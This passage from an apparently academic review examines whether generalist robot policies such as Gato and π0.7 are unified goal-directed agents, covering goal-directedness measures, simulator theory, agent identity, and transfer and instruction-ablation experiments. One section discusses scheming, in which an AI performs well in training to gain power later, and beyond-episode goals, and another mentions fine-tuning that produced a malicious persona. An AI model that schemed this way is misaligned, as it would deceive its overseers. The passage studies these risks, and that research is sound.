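There may be exceptions. Zhu points out that past observations and actions can help a policy work out how its environment behaves. A network that sees enough of this history, and was trained on commands whose effects varied, might detect that the gripper was reversed and send the opposite command. It would then be adapting with its weights frozen, which would make the running policy an agent in its own right.

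The same method can find one agent or several in the same system. Many reinforcement-learning systems combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues find two agents here, because the actor tries only to follow the critic's advice and the critic tries only to predict accurately. With fewer variables in the model, they find a single agent that pursues reward. They accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables the modeller chooses. Their procedure also wrongly identifies a human and a robot with a shared objective as a single agent, and it could probably do the same with a bundle of services working for one client.

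### Goal-directedness as a number

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They define a system as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it is trying to bring about that outcome predicts its behaviour better than chance.

The calculation starts with a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value. For every level of success that is possible under U, it finds the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies, written π′ below, show what pursuing U would look like at every degree of competence. For a single choice among n actions, the score of an observed policy π is

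MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ log π′(action | inputs) − log(1/n) ]

E_π averages over the situations π meets and the actions it takes in them. When there are several choices in a row, the terms add up over the sequence. In a single choice, π′ gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β ranges from minus infinity to infinity and represents how strongly the system pursues or avoids the goal.

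Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, whether the cheese is on its left or right. The best-fitting π′ does the same, and its average log probability is −0.50. A coin flip would get −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a random one scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident.

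MEG measures the policy, meaning the frozen weights as they behave over a range of situations, regardless of how those weights came about. MacDermott and colleagues say that when a system takes an instruction as input, the utility function must be able to depend on that instruction. Otherwise a perfectly obedient robot seems to have no particular goal.

### Two objects and one instruction

Suppose a robot has a red cup and a blue cup in front of it, and the instruction names either one with equal chance. One policy takes the named cup 95 percent of the time. Another ignores the instruction and always takes the red one. The formula gives these scores, in nats:

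| Policy | Goal: take the named cup | Goal: take the red cup |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys 95 percent of the time | 0.49 | 0 |
| Always takes the red cup | 0 | 0.69 |

For the obedient policy and the goal of taking the named cup, the best π′ also takes that cup 95 percent of the time, and the score is

0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 + ln 2 ≈ 0.49

The obedient policy takes the red cup half the time. A π′ that optimizes only for redness ignores the instruction, so it can predict the obedient policy's choices no better than a coin flip, and the obedient policy scores zero for the goal of taking the red cup. The policy that always takes the red cup takes the named cup half the time by chance, so it scores zero for the goal of taking the named cup.

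These numbers make the policy that ignores its instructions look like the one with a fixed goal. Its score of 0.69 is the higher of the two positive scores, but only because it makes no mistakes. A policy that followed its instructions without error would score the same.

But the scores hold only for the scenes in the test. Suppose the red cup was on the left in every training recording and every test, and the robot has learned to reach left. "Take the red cup" and "take the left cup" then both score 0.69. If a researcher swaps the cups in half the scenes, the score for the red cup falls to zero while the score for the left cup stays at 0.69. Suppose also that the robot reaches left only when there is a plate on the table, and right when there isn't. If half the scenes have a plate, the score for the left cup falls to zero as well. This is a scene shortcut, in which the policy chooses its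 task from what is visible instead of from the instruction. It looks strongly goal-directed within each kind of scene, but it doesn't pursue the same outcome in both.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that deliberately changing the situation might separate true goals from spurious ones. In the cup example, that means moving the cups and adding and removing plates. If the policy still took the red cup wherever it stood, whatever else was on the table and whatever the instruction, there would be much better reason to attribute a persistent goal to it, even if that goal was trivial.

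Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or merely to own it, and they argue that observed behaviour often fits several of these goals equally well. On their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The swapped cups support their point, but also show that more tests can remove some of the ambiguity. They also discuss a method that first estimates what a system is capable of and then measures how fully it uses that capability. Robots need something like this, because a policy that scores 0.49 may have understood every instruction and grabbed the wrong cup one time in twenty out of clumsiness.

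Language-model agents can be similarly drawn to the wrong object. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moving through simulated grids responded sensibly to harder tasks and was unaffected by irrelevant changes to the grid, but goal-like cues unrelated to the task still biased its behaviour.

### Goals within an episode and beyond it

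A persistent goal can be short-sighted. A robot that takes the red cup in every episode acts on the same goal each time, but that goal concerns only the current episode. If the robot hid the cup so as to have it tomorrow, its goal would extend beyond the episode. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He lists beyond-episode goals among the requirements for this kind of scheming, since a system that cares only about the current episode has little to gain from power afterwards.

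Carlsmith also distinguishes two concepts of an episode. The incentivized episode is the period whose results training rewards or penalises. The intuitive episode is what a person would call one attempt. For policies trained by imitation, the incentivized episode is short. Putting a cup in the sink takes π0.7 perhaps twenty seconds, but its training compares one predicted chunk of movement at a time with a demonstrated chunk, about a second long on a fast robot. The loss does not depend on whether the cup reaches the sink. Gato's loss works the same way, token by token. Training therefore gives these weights no direct incentive to optimise for how the attempt ends or for anything that happens after it.

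Any concern with longer-term outcomes would have to come from the data. Human demonstrators may have had reasons that went beyond the recording, such as wanting a tidy kitchen for the evening, but the network can copy their movements without those reasons. Further training that rewards success at the whole task would extend the incentivized episode to the full attempt, and a reward for keeping the kitchen clean all week would extend it much further.

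One of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems helps with detecting beyond-episode goals. Suppose a robot's actions can affect next week only through the state in which it leaves the kitchen. The policy must then score at least as high for some goal about that final state as for any goal about next week. Observers needn't wait a week, because a long-range goal would show up as an unexplained regularity in how the robot leaves things, such as a cupboard door that is always open. But this evidence doesn't show how far ahead the goal extends. The robot may have learned to leave the cupboard open from a demonstrator who never closed it.

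### Simulators and their characters

A network can also produce many agents without being one. The pseudonymous writer Janus made this case for language models in 2022. A model that has learned to predict text can continue the words of almost any character, and Janus argued that the goals belong to these characters, or simulacra, and that the network is only a simulator. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) develops the idea and defines the simulator as the base model plus a text-sampling procedure and a user interface. The simulator is more powerful than any of its characters in the sense that they exist only through it, but weaker in the sense that a character can play the part of a full agent, while the simulator plays no part itself.

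Gato fits this picture well. Its training prompts came from other episodes by the same source agent, so the network learned to continue the behaviour of whichever expert appeared in the prompt. When a few wrong actions lead Gato to infer that it is doing another task, it resembles a simulator that has slipped into another character. π0.7 fits even better in one respect, because the quality setting in its prompt determines whether it imitates good or poor episodes.

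The characters a robot policy can play are much narrower than a language model's, though. Text is full of people with ambitions and plans that last for years, while a block-stacking dataset contains little except attempts to stack blocks. The worry that a simulator might produce a schemer therefore applies less to Gato's motor skills than to a chatbot. It applies somewhat more to a vision-language-action model, whose backbone was trained on a great deal of text. But saying that a robot is only playing a part is less reassuring. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* notes that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the role-play has real effects, for instance through email, and a robot arm has real effects whenever it moves.

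Many researchers now think that the simulator view understates how settled a language model's character can be. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe a newer view in which later training and system prompts shape a persona, usually a helpful assistant, that the model plays by default. They also describe cases where fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code gave it a broadly malicious persona in unrelated contexts. The nearest thing to a default persona in π0.7 is its standard prompt, with quality 5 and no mistakes, which an operator can change with a few words. Experiments could test whether careless demonstrations of one task can make a robot careless at all of them.

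### Weights, running instance or conversation

If these systems contain an agent, we should be able to say where it begins and ends. Philosophers have worked on this question mainly for chatbots. Beckmann and Butlin set out the main candidates, and the last column of the table applies each one to a robot policy.

| Candidate | For a chatbot | Main objection | For a robot policy |
|---|---|---|---|
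| Model | The architecture and weights | It behaves too differently in different contexts to have one set of beliefs and desires | The objection holds, since Gato plays Atari, chats and stacks blocks |
| Physical instance | A machine running the model | One conversation can move between machines, and one machine can serve many conversations | The objection is weaker if each robot has its own computer |
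| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | The service may change models partway through | The counterpart is one episode, though little may carry over from pass to pass |
| Thread | Successive virtual instances that take over the same conversation | It spreads one individual over several models and machines | It needs a lasting record, which an orchestrator keeps outside the policy |

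David Chalmers favours the thread. The abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the things we talk to as "quasi-agents", virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, rejects all four candidates. He argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for anything with a mind to persist.

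Beckmann and Butlin reply that a transformer carries much more than the transcript from step to step, because at each new token it draws on internal results already computed for earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, they count 64,000 connections from earlier tokens to the 101st, each carrying 128 numbers. They think this favours the virtual instance.

The reply is much weaker for robots. A policy that takes in only the current images, the joint positions and the instruction carries nothing internal from one chunk of actions to the next, and it has no transcript either. It can tell that it has picked up the cup only because the cup is visible in the gripper. Birch's argument works better for such a policy than for the chatbots he had in mind, and the individual, if there is one, lasts about a second. Gato's context window does connect successive moments,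 but in block stacking it covers only a fraction of a second.

Much of the case for minds in language models also starts from what they seem to believe and want in conversation. Chalmers asks that the entity we pick out really have the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires it appears to have. A policy that outputs joint movements doesn't describe its beliefs or desires, so an observer has to infer any desires from its movements, and the cups example shows how easily that can go wrong.

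*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that the identity of an AI agent does not depend on physical continuity, and that AI systems have little of it anyway. A robot arm does have physical continuity, but this belongs only to the arm, since engineers can load new weights into it overnight or load the same weights into a hundred arms. The body helps us find out which robot broke a cup, but to predict whether another robot will break one too, we need to know that robot's weights, its prompt and what it can see.

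## Experiments comparing generalists with specialists

Experiments can help determine whether a policy's weights hold one competence or many. Researchers can train one network on all the data and others on parts of it, then compare their performance to see whether tasks that share a network help or hurt one another.

### How the comparison works

The usual design starts by holding out a task. Researchers choose one, such as assembling two parts with a robot arm, and remove every recording of it from the training data. They train a generalist on all the remaining data and a second network on only part of it, perhaps only on other tasks for the same arm. Both networks then train further on the same n demonstrations of the missing task, and the researchers measure how often each succeeds. If S_all(n) and S_part(n) are the two success rates, the transfer from the extra tasks is

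T(n) = S_all(n) − S_part(n)

A positive value means the extra tasks helped, and a negative value means they hurt. With n = 0, the test shows whether a network can do the task without any practice. As n grows, the difference usually shrinks, because practice at the task makes up for what a network didn't learn before. The second network should already be trained on a similar task, because almost any earlier training looks useful compared with random weights.

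Researchers also compare networks on tasks that were in the training data. For example, they train one policy on five robots and a separate policy on each robot, then see whether sharing a policy helps or hurts performance.

The amount of data can distort both kinds of comparison. If a specialist trains for 60,000 steps on one robot and a generalist trains for 60,000 steps on five, the generalist spends about 12,000 steps on each. It may do worse because learning to control one robot interferes with learning to control another, or only because it had a fifth as much training on each. Training it for 300,000 steps would fix this but would give it five times as much training as any specialist. Network size causes a similar problem, since five specialists together have five times as many weights as one generalist of the same design. A generalist may do worse because its network is too small,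 which a larger network would fix.

Fine-tuning further complicates these comparisons, because a score after fine-tuning shows how quickly a network learns rather than what it could already do. If researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the generalist for each new task, they end up with one specialist per task, and each copy may have lost some of its old skills.

Robot trials are also slow, so researchers often make only 20 attempts per task. With 20 attempts, a policy whose true success rate is 80 percent will score below 70 or above 90 percent about one time in six. A difference of five or ten points on a single task is therefore weak evidence that one policy is better than another.

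### Gato's four held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues held out four tasks from different domains: swinging up a pole on a cart, assembly with a simulated robot arm, collecting apples in DeepMind Lab's 3D mazes, and Atari boxing. They compared four starting points for each task. Because this meant training several new networks, they used a version of Gato with 364 million weights to reduce computation. The table shows how each starting point did after fine-tuning on the new task.

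| Held-out task | All the data | Same domain only | Text and images only | No earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Best | Second | No help | Baseline |
| Robot-arm assembly | Best, by a smaller margin | Second | Worse than baseline | Baseline |
| Apples in DeepMind Lab | Near the maximum score | Near the maximum score | Some help | Baseline |
| Atari boxing | Worse than baseline | Worse than baseline | Worse than baseline | Best |

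The pole task gives the best evidence of transfer between domains. Training on text and images alone didn't help with it. Training on all the data therefore probably beat training on the same domain alone because it included control tasks from other domains, such as the robot arms or the other simulated bodies. But the full dataset also contained more recordings, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the data's amount and variety.

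In DeepMind Lab, training on other domains could add little, because training on the other mazes already brought the score close to its maximum of 19. Training on text and images alone did help. Reed and colleagues suggest this is because the simulated mazes look fairly natural, so a network that learns to caption photographs learns something useful about them.

In Boxing, by contrast, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better than all three pretrained ones. Reed and colleagues suggest that this is because the game looks too different from the rest of the data. That would explain why pretraining on photographs and robot arms didn't help, but one of the three pretrained networks had trained only on other Atari games. If the explanation is right, Atari games must differ from one another nearly as much as they differ from photographs. That is plausible, since each has its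 own graphics and rules, but then we couldn't assume that a network can share much between games just because Atari is treated as a single domain.

Sharing one network across many kinds of task may have lowered Gato's Atari performance. Reed and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture and the same 1.18 billion weights as the full Gato on 51 Atari games alone. It beat the average human on 44 games, while Gato did so on 23. It fell short only on the seven games where the agents that supplied the demonstrations had also scored below the human average.

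This comparison is better than most because the two networks are the same size, but it leaves two explanations open. The 51 games made up only 9.5 percent of Gato's training sequences, so if the two training runs were equally long, the Atari-only network had about ten times as much practice at them. Gato also had to fit hundreds of other tasks into the same number of weights, and Reed and colleagues take the result as a sign that a larger Gato might do better. The specialist was also partly a generalist, because it played 51 games with one set of weights.

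Gato came closer to the specialists on other tasks. On the hardest level of BabyAI, a set of instruction-following puzzles, it scored 75 percent. Two earlier networks scored 77 and 90 percent after training on that level alone with a million demonstrations. Gato trained on an average of about 100,000 episodes per BabyAI level, although practice on the easier levels may have helped with the hardest. When stacking real blocks of unfamiliar shapes, it succeeded 24.5 percent of the time on one set of shapes and 50.5 percent on another, compared with 23 and 39.3 percent for a policy trained only to stack.

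Gato's largest advantage over any rival was in stacking blue on green, but that rival had never stacked anything before, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training across domains. The benefit of earlier training can also fade quickly. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato on demonstrations with the unfamiliar shapes. After only 10 episodes, it matched the agent that had produced the demonstrations, and after 100 or 1,000 it did slightly better. By then it was learning most of what it needed from the demonstrations.

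Gato was small by today's standards, and Reed and colleagues trained it from random weights. Recent robot policies start from networks pretrained on images and language, so the same comparisons could give different results.

### One joint policy or several tuned ones

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from developers who tested their own systems on their own robots. Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with specialists that Physical Intelligence had previously tuned by reinforcement learning, each for a single job, such as making espresso, building boxes or folding laundry. The single network roughly matched them all and had more successes per hour at building boxes and folding varied laundry.

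π0.7's training data included recordings of these specialists performing their tasks, and a version trained without any recordings of robots acting autonomously did significantly worse on all of these tasks. The comparison with the specialists shows that one network can learn skills from several of them without the skills interfering with each other. It gives no evidence that learning one task, such as making espresso, made the network better at another, such as doing laundry.

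*RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) tested more directly whether tasks help one another. The team, at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, built a vision-language-action model and fine-tuned it both as a separate policy for each task and as a single policy for all the tasks and robots together. Two of the three test tasks, sprinkling petals and pouring wine, used a two-armed robot with grippers. The third, picking up spatulas, used a different robot with human-like hands.

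Robots with different bodies need different commands, so the researchers gave the joint policy an output with 81 numbers, grouped by body part. Each robot uses the groups for the parts it has and ignores the rest. Both test robots use the group for arm joints, but they use different groups for their hands because one has grippers and the other has fingers. Training on either robot can therefore improve the part of the output that moves the arms.

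The joint policy succeeded in 91.67 percent of attempts and the separate policies in 86.67 percent, a difference of three attempts out of 60. All three came from pouring wine, where the joint policy succeeded 19 times out of 20 and the separate one 16 times. The joint and separate policies tied on the other two tasks. If both policies were equally good at pouring, chance would divide the five failures at least this unevenly about a third of the time.

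Even if the improvement is real, it may not have come from the other robot. Both tasks on the two-armed robot involve tipping a container to pour something out, so pouring petals could have helped with pouring wine. The result suggests that joint training did no obvious harm, and Li and colleagues describe it the same way.

Other researchers found substantial harm. In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on five sources of data and a separate policy on each source. The sources were two humanoid-style robots, a single arm with a robotic hand, and two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa. They tested 12 tasks on the real robots, with 20 attempts at each.

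| Training | Real robots | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one policy per source | 60.8% | 98.3% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, one pooled policy | 50.0% | 96.2% | 50.8% |
| Selective, one policy per source | 67.1% | 97.8% | 55.6% |
| Selective, one pooled policy | 63.8% | 97.4% | 55.0% |

Under ordinary training, the pooled policy did 10 or 15 points worse than the separate policies on all 12 tasks. Such a consistent gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

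The selective method gives more weight to recordings in which the robot's actions had a clear, recognisable effect. Each recording includes a camera image from shortly after the actions. A small extra network receives the situation and the actions, and tries to pick that image out of a pool that also contains images from other recordings. If it can do this easily, the recording can count up to four times as much as usual. If it can't, perhaps because the operator hesitated or made a mistake, the recording can count as little as a quarter as much.

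With this weighting, pooling led to eight fewer successes in 240 attempts, compared with 26 fewer under ordinary training. The pooled policy improved on two multi-step tasks, clearing a desk and putting things in a drawer, but only by one success each. Since the network and data were unchanged, a good part of the interference seems to have come from how training handled conflicting recordings, not from a basic incompatibility between the skills.

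Zhang and colleagues gave every run the same 60,000 training steps, so the pooled policy had to divide its steps among five sources, while each separate policy used all of its steps on one. Some of the drop may therefore come from too little training on each source, and the selective method might have helped partly by concentrating the limited training on the clearest examples. A pooled run of 300,000 steps would help show how much the limited training affected these results.

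Ai and colleagues found a similar kind of interference within a single task. They sorted recordings of people using robots to fold laundry by quality and speed, and trained new networks on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent and on all of them. Adding the worse recordings could make the network worse, but when the prompt included labels for quality and speed, the network kept improving as the data grew. Recordings that show different movements for the same input train the network toward conflicting outputs, and a label that tells them apart removes the conflict. This suggests that some interference between tasks comes from prompts that contain too little information.

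The robot developer BeingBeyond reports a much smaller loss in performance from pooling in *Being-H0.5* (2026), which describes the policy that Zhang and colleagues started from. BeingBeyond compared a generalist for five robots with specialists for each robot, across ten or so tasks. The specialists did best in most categories, but the generalist was only slightly behind in precise placement, long tasks and two-handed work. The generalist did better in some settings where tasks shared many steps.

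BeingBeyond guarded against bias more carefully than most. A program chose which policy to run and set the layout of the objects, and the person who scored each attempt didn't know which policy was in control. Even so, its small gap is hard to reconcile with the drop of nearly 11 points that Zhang and colleagues found. The two experiments pooled different sources, and only Zhang and colleagues mixed in simulated kitchens. Some of Zhang's team also work at BeingBeyond, so the disagreement isn't between rival laboratories. But each result suits the group that reported it, since BeingBeyond was presenting a generalist and Zhang's team was presenting a fix for interference. An outside team could settle much of this by running both comparisons on the same robots.

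### Tasks on robots with no data for them

A bundle can match a generalist on familiar tasks, so new combinations of task and robot are more informative. The possible combinations form a grid with a row for each robot and a column for each task, and training fills in only some of the squares.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on several combinations of task and robot for which they had no recordings. In one test, they asked it to fold shirts with a pair of industrial arms called the UR5e. Most of their recordings of folding laundry came from a pair of light arms, and none came from the UR5e, which is larger, heavier, mounted differently and harder to control precisely. π0.7 succeeded 80 percent of the time and completed 85.6 percent of the steps on average.

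For comparison, ten people who averaged 375 hours of practice controlling robots remotely, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e, tried the same task. They succeeded 80.6 percent of the time and completed 90.9 percent of the steps. On the light arms, people often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits that robot better. It must have combined what it had learned about shirts with what it had learned about the arms.

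Folding improved significantly when a separate image generator supplied the policy with subgoal images. Ai and colleagues think the generator is better at drawing the analogy between the two robots. Some of the transfer therefore happened outside the policy, in a network trained on images and videos from the web.

Comparisons with older models from the same company show that this ability is recent and uneven. When the training data for packing a backpack came from the UR5e and the test used smaller arms, π0.5 did very poorly, while π0.6 still did well. The training and test robots differed more in a task of putting a shirt in a bag. The training data came from a two-armed robot that holds the bag open with one arm, but the test robot had only one arm. π0.7 did significantly better on this task than either older model.

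BeingBeyond found a weaker version of the same effect. After joint training, it tested its generalist on a humanoid robot, using tasks that it had recorded only on other robots, such as flipping a package to scan it, or opening a drawer and putting something inside. The policy went through roughly the right steps and sometimes finished, but its movements were imprecise. The success rate, which BeingBeyond describes as non-zero, shows that something carried over between robots but is too low to be useful.

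The policy's design also includes some of the division that the services model would predict. Its action module has a part that all robots share and several specialised parts, which the network selects according to the robot and the task. When this generalist does something new with a humanoid, it may be combining a shared skill with a specialised one, which is transfer, but within a network that engineers designed as a partial bundle.

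π0.7 also did short tasks that Ai and colleagues had never deliberately recorded on any robot, such as spinning a desk fan, wiping headphones and scooping rice into a cooker. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from that one instruction, but it could when a person talked it through steps such as "open the air fryer". In the sweet-potato case, the person supplied the plan, and the policy's own contribution was to carry out each step with unfamiliar objects.

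Ai and colleagues then ran the best-controlled experiment in this group. They trained two networks of the same design, one without the 20 percent of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and the other without a random 20 percent. They didn't fine-tune either network on the test tasks. The one that had lost the varied data did significantly worse on the unfamiliar tasks. Both networks had the same amount of data, so the variety itself helped.

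But varied data is also more likely to contain close relatives of a test task. A network that has wiped plates, tables and spectacles may need to learn very little to wipe headphones. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with a dataset this large, they can't be sure which tasks are really new, because a skill may appear under another label or within a different task. They think π0.7 may often be remixing its training data, and they argue that remixing is the essence of this kind of generalisation. They report that success usually exceeds 90 percent on familiar tasks and falls to between 60 and 80 percent on unfamiliar ones.

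### What transfer says about unity

A bundle with one specialist per task could not fold a shirt with the UR5e. The policy could still be a bundle of smaller parts, but those parts would have to work well together in combinations that nobody trained. The more freely they combine, the less it matters whether we call them separate skills or one skill with many components.

Interference between tasks limits this unity. If every task used the same general understanding of objects and movement, adding more robots should rarely hurt, but the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way did worse on every task. Leaving aside differences in practice, a policy whose tasks interfere has shared machinery that suits some tasks better than others, which is also evidence that the policy isn't a strict lookup table.

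The experiments suggest that joint training brings small gains or moderate losses on tasks the network was trained on, and that its main benefit is on combinations not seen in training. A factory that needs a robot to do one job well may still be better off with a specialist. This fits Drexler's expectation that broadening a single system brings diminishing returns, but only for a fixed list of tasks. When the list is open-ended, nobody can train a specialist for every combination in advance, so the generalist has an advantage that would be hard to match with a collection of services.

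### Whether a shared base explains the transfer

Defenders of the bundle view have a good reply to this evidence. Most current robot policies start from a large pretrained base, and fine-tuning then adds the skills. The skills could be separate and still improve one another's scores because they draw on the same base, just as apps on a phone are separate even though they share an operating system.

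Some evidence suggests that the choice of base model matters more than training tasks together. Li and colleagues tested separate policies for three tasks, changing only the base model. With a general vision-language model from the Qwen family, the policies succeeded in 36 of 60 attempts. With RynnBrain, which had extra training in judging space, finding where to grip things and planning manipulation, they succeeded in 52. Changing the base model therefore added 16 successes, while training the tasks together added three.

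BeingBeyond's results also show how much a generalist can depend on pretraining. Being-H0.5 was pretrained on 35,000 hours of data, including 16,000 hours of first-person video of people. When its developers skipped this stage and trained directly on their own tasks, the specialists still worked to some extent, but the generalist became much worse and fell behind them. Without shared knowledge from pretraining, learning from several robots together seems mostly to have caused interference.

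The reply can't explain everything, though. If all the sharing came from the base, adding robot tasks on top of a fixed base should not improve performance on other tasks. In Ai and colleagues' experiment removing varied data, both networks started from the same pretrained model, but the one trained on more varied robot tasks did better on unfamiliar ones. Gato, which had no pretrained base, learned to swing up the pole faster after training on other control tasks, though training on text and images had not helped.

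The reply also concedes that the tasks share some competence. Picking up a mug requires knowing where to grip it, and RynnBrain uses one network to supply that knowledge for every task. If most of what makes a skill work is in this shared base, the separate part may be small, perhaps little more than how a particular robot moves. The comparison with phone apps would then be misleading, since an operating system doesn't do most of an app's job. Success rates alone can't show where a skill is stored, so researchers have to look inside the networks or change them to find out how large the separate part is.

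Transfer affects how far an unwanted habit would spread, though neither transfer nor interference shows whether a policy has lasting goals. If one set of laundry recordings taught a policy with shared skills to snatch at cloth, it might also snatch at cups, whereas a policy with separate skills would snatch only at laundry.

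## Experiments that change the instruction

If a generalist policy is a service in Drexler's sense, it should act when a client asks and deliver what the client asked for. In principle, Gato and the vision-language-action models do this, since a program supplies the task on every pass. But good scores on familiar tasks don't show that the instruction had any effect, because a robot that always puts the soup in the basket would also succeed whenever it was asked to do that.

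Researchers test whether a policy uses its instruction by changing the words while keeping the objects, the robot's starting position and the weights the same. The new instruction may be an empty string, random letters, an unrelated sentence, the old instruction with "do not" in front, or a request for something else on the table. If the robot still does the usual task when the instruction is empty, it didn't need the instruction to choose that task. If it fails, the result is harder to interpret, because an input unlike the training data can disrupt a network for reasons that have little to do with understanding. Asking for a different object is a stricter test because the request is clear, the robot could carry it out, and observers can see which object it goes for.

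Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects around a table. Its four suites contain ten tasks each. In the Object, Spatial and Long suites, each scene goes with a single task, such as putting the salad dressing in a basket in the Object suite. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so a picture of the table doesn't show whether the bowl should go on the stove or in the drawer.

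### A model that never saw an instruction

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on images alone, with the instructions hidden. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks it succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.8 percent for the same kind of model with instructions. On LIBERO's Object suite it succeeded 99.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the instructed model. On the Goal suite it succeeded 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 97.4 percent for the instructed model. The Goal suite has ten tasks, so a robot that picked one without knowing which was intended would succeed about 10 percent of the time.

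Lian and colleagues blame the way people collect robot data. An operator usually repeats one task in one scene, so anyone who has seen the scene can guess the instruction. They express the consequence as an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Let ℓ be the instruction, a the action and v what the cameras show. H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the scene is known, and I(ℓ; a | v) measures how much knowing either the instruction or the action then reduces uncertainty about the other. H is roughly zero in the Object suite and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, in the Goal suite, which has ten equally common tasks. When H is zero, a policy can imitate its recordings perfectly without using the instruction, so the training loss doesn't push it to start using it.

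This experiment shows that a shortcut is available in the data, but a model trained with instructions may not take it, since it could learn to use the words, the scene or both. To find out which it uses, researchers have to change the instructions given to such a model.

### Empty, scrambled and negated instructions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced the salad-dressing instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The robot made nearly the same movements as before and reached for the salad dressing. When they restored the original instruction but put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the robot took the soup. When they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. These are illustrated examples without success rates, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

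In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave five vision-language-action models an empty instruction and recorded how often each one still completed the usual task. π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, did so 31.6 percent of the time on the Object suite and 5.8 percent on the Goal suite, compared with 91.0 and 92.6 percent with the correct instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with unrelated sentences. They also included two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict video as well as actions.

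The table shows how often each policy completed the usual task. With normal instructions, these policies all scored above 90 percent on both suites, as did the instructed counterpart of Lian and colleagues' model.

| Policy | Instruction at test | Object suite | Goal suite | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without instructions | None | 99.6% | 9.8% | Lian and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Empty | 96.0% | 12.0% | Grant and colleagues |
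| GR00T N1.5 | Empty | 70.0% | 0.0% | Grant and colleagues |
| X-VLA | Empty | 60.0% | 10.0% | Grant and colleagues |
| π0.5 | Empty | 31.6% | 5.8% | Grant and colleagues |
| FastWAM | Unrelated sentence | 87.0% | 4.8% | Jiang and colleagues |
| π0.5 | Unrelated sentence | 64.9% | 11.7% | Jiang and colleagues |
| GR00T N1.7 | Unrelated sentence | 52.8% | 4.0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| LingBot-VA | Unrelated sentence | 49.2% | 12.0% | Jiang and colleagues |

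The three teams' results agree closely on the Goal suite, where every policy dropped to about the level of guessing or below. Results on the Object suite varied much more, but every policy did far better there than on the Goal suite. So whether a policy needs its instruction depends largely on whether the task is clear from the scene alone.

SmolVLA is the exception on the Object suite. It succeeded 89.2 percent of the time with the right instruction but failed all 500 trials with an empty one, and no other policy came close to zero on this suite. The trials were not very varied, because Grant and colleagues ran each of the ten tasks 50 times from a single starting layout. A copy of SmolVLA trained for MetaWorld, a different benchmark, succeeded 82 percent of the time on easy tasks with an empty instruction and 85 percent with the right one. The network's design therefore can't explain why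 the LIBERO copy behaved like a service that does nothing useful without a request, so the cause must be something in its training data or procedure.

Grant and colleagues also told π0.5 not to do its task. It did the task in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 of 30 when they asked for it normally. The difference is probably chance, but "do not" clearly didn't stop the robot. The negated instruction still names the object and the action, and the training recordings presumably contain only instructions that somebody carried out, so they would include no examples of an instruction to leave something alone.

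### Asking for another object on the table

If only one task makes sense in a scene, a robot that does it when given an empty instruction might be helpfully following a sensible default. That doesn't explain why a robot would do the same task when the instruction clearly asks for something else.

Jiang and colleagues took the ten scenes of the Object suite, each with six objects in reach, and changed only the name of the object the robot was to pick up. All four of their policies mostly went for the scene's usual object. π0.5 did so in 86.5 percent of trials and went for the requested object in 13 percent. The other three went for the requested object in less than 2 percent. On real robots in six scenes, π0.5 went for the requested object 10.8 percent of the time and GR00T N1.7 4.2 percent. The robots usually picked up the wrong object successfully, so clumsiness doesn't explain the failure.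 The networks also retained the request, since Jiang and colleagues could still read the requested object's name from the networks' internal activations.

A robot that goes for the wrong object might be recognising the scene and repeating what it usually did there, or it might be using the name in the instruction to recall where that object stood during training and going to that spot regardless of what is there now. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by testing six models on five tasks from the Object suite and recording where the gripper first closed. (This is not the team that pooled robot data in the previous section.)

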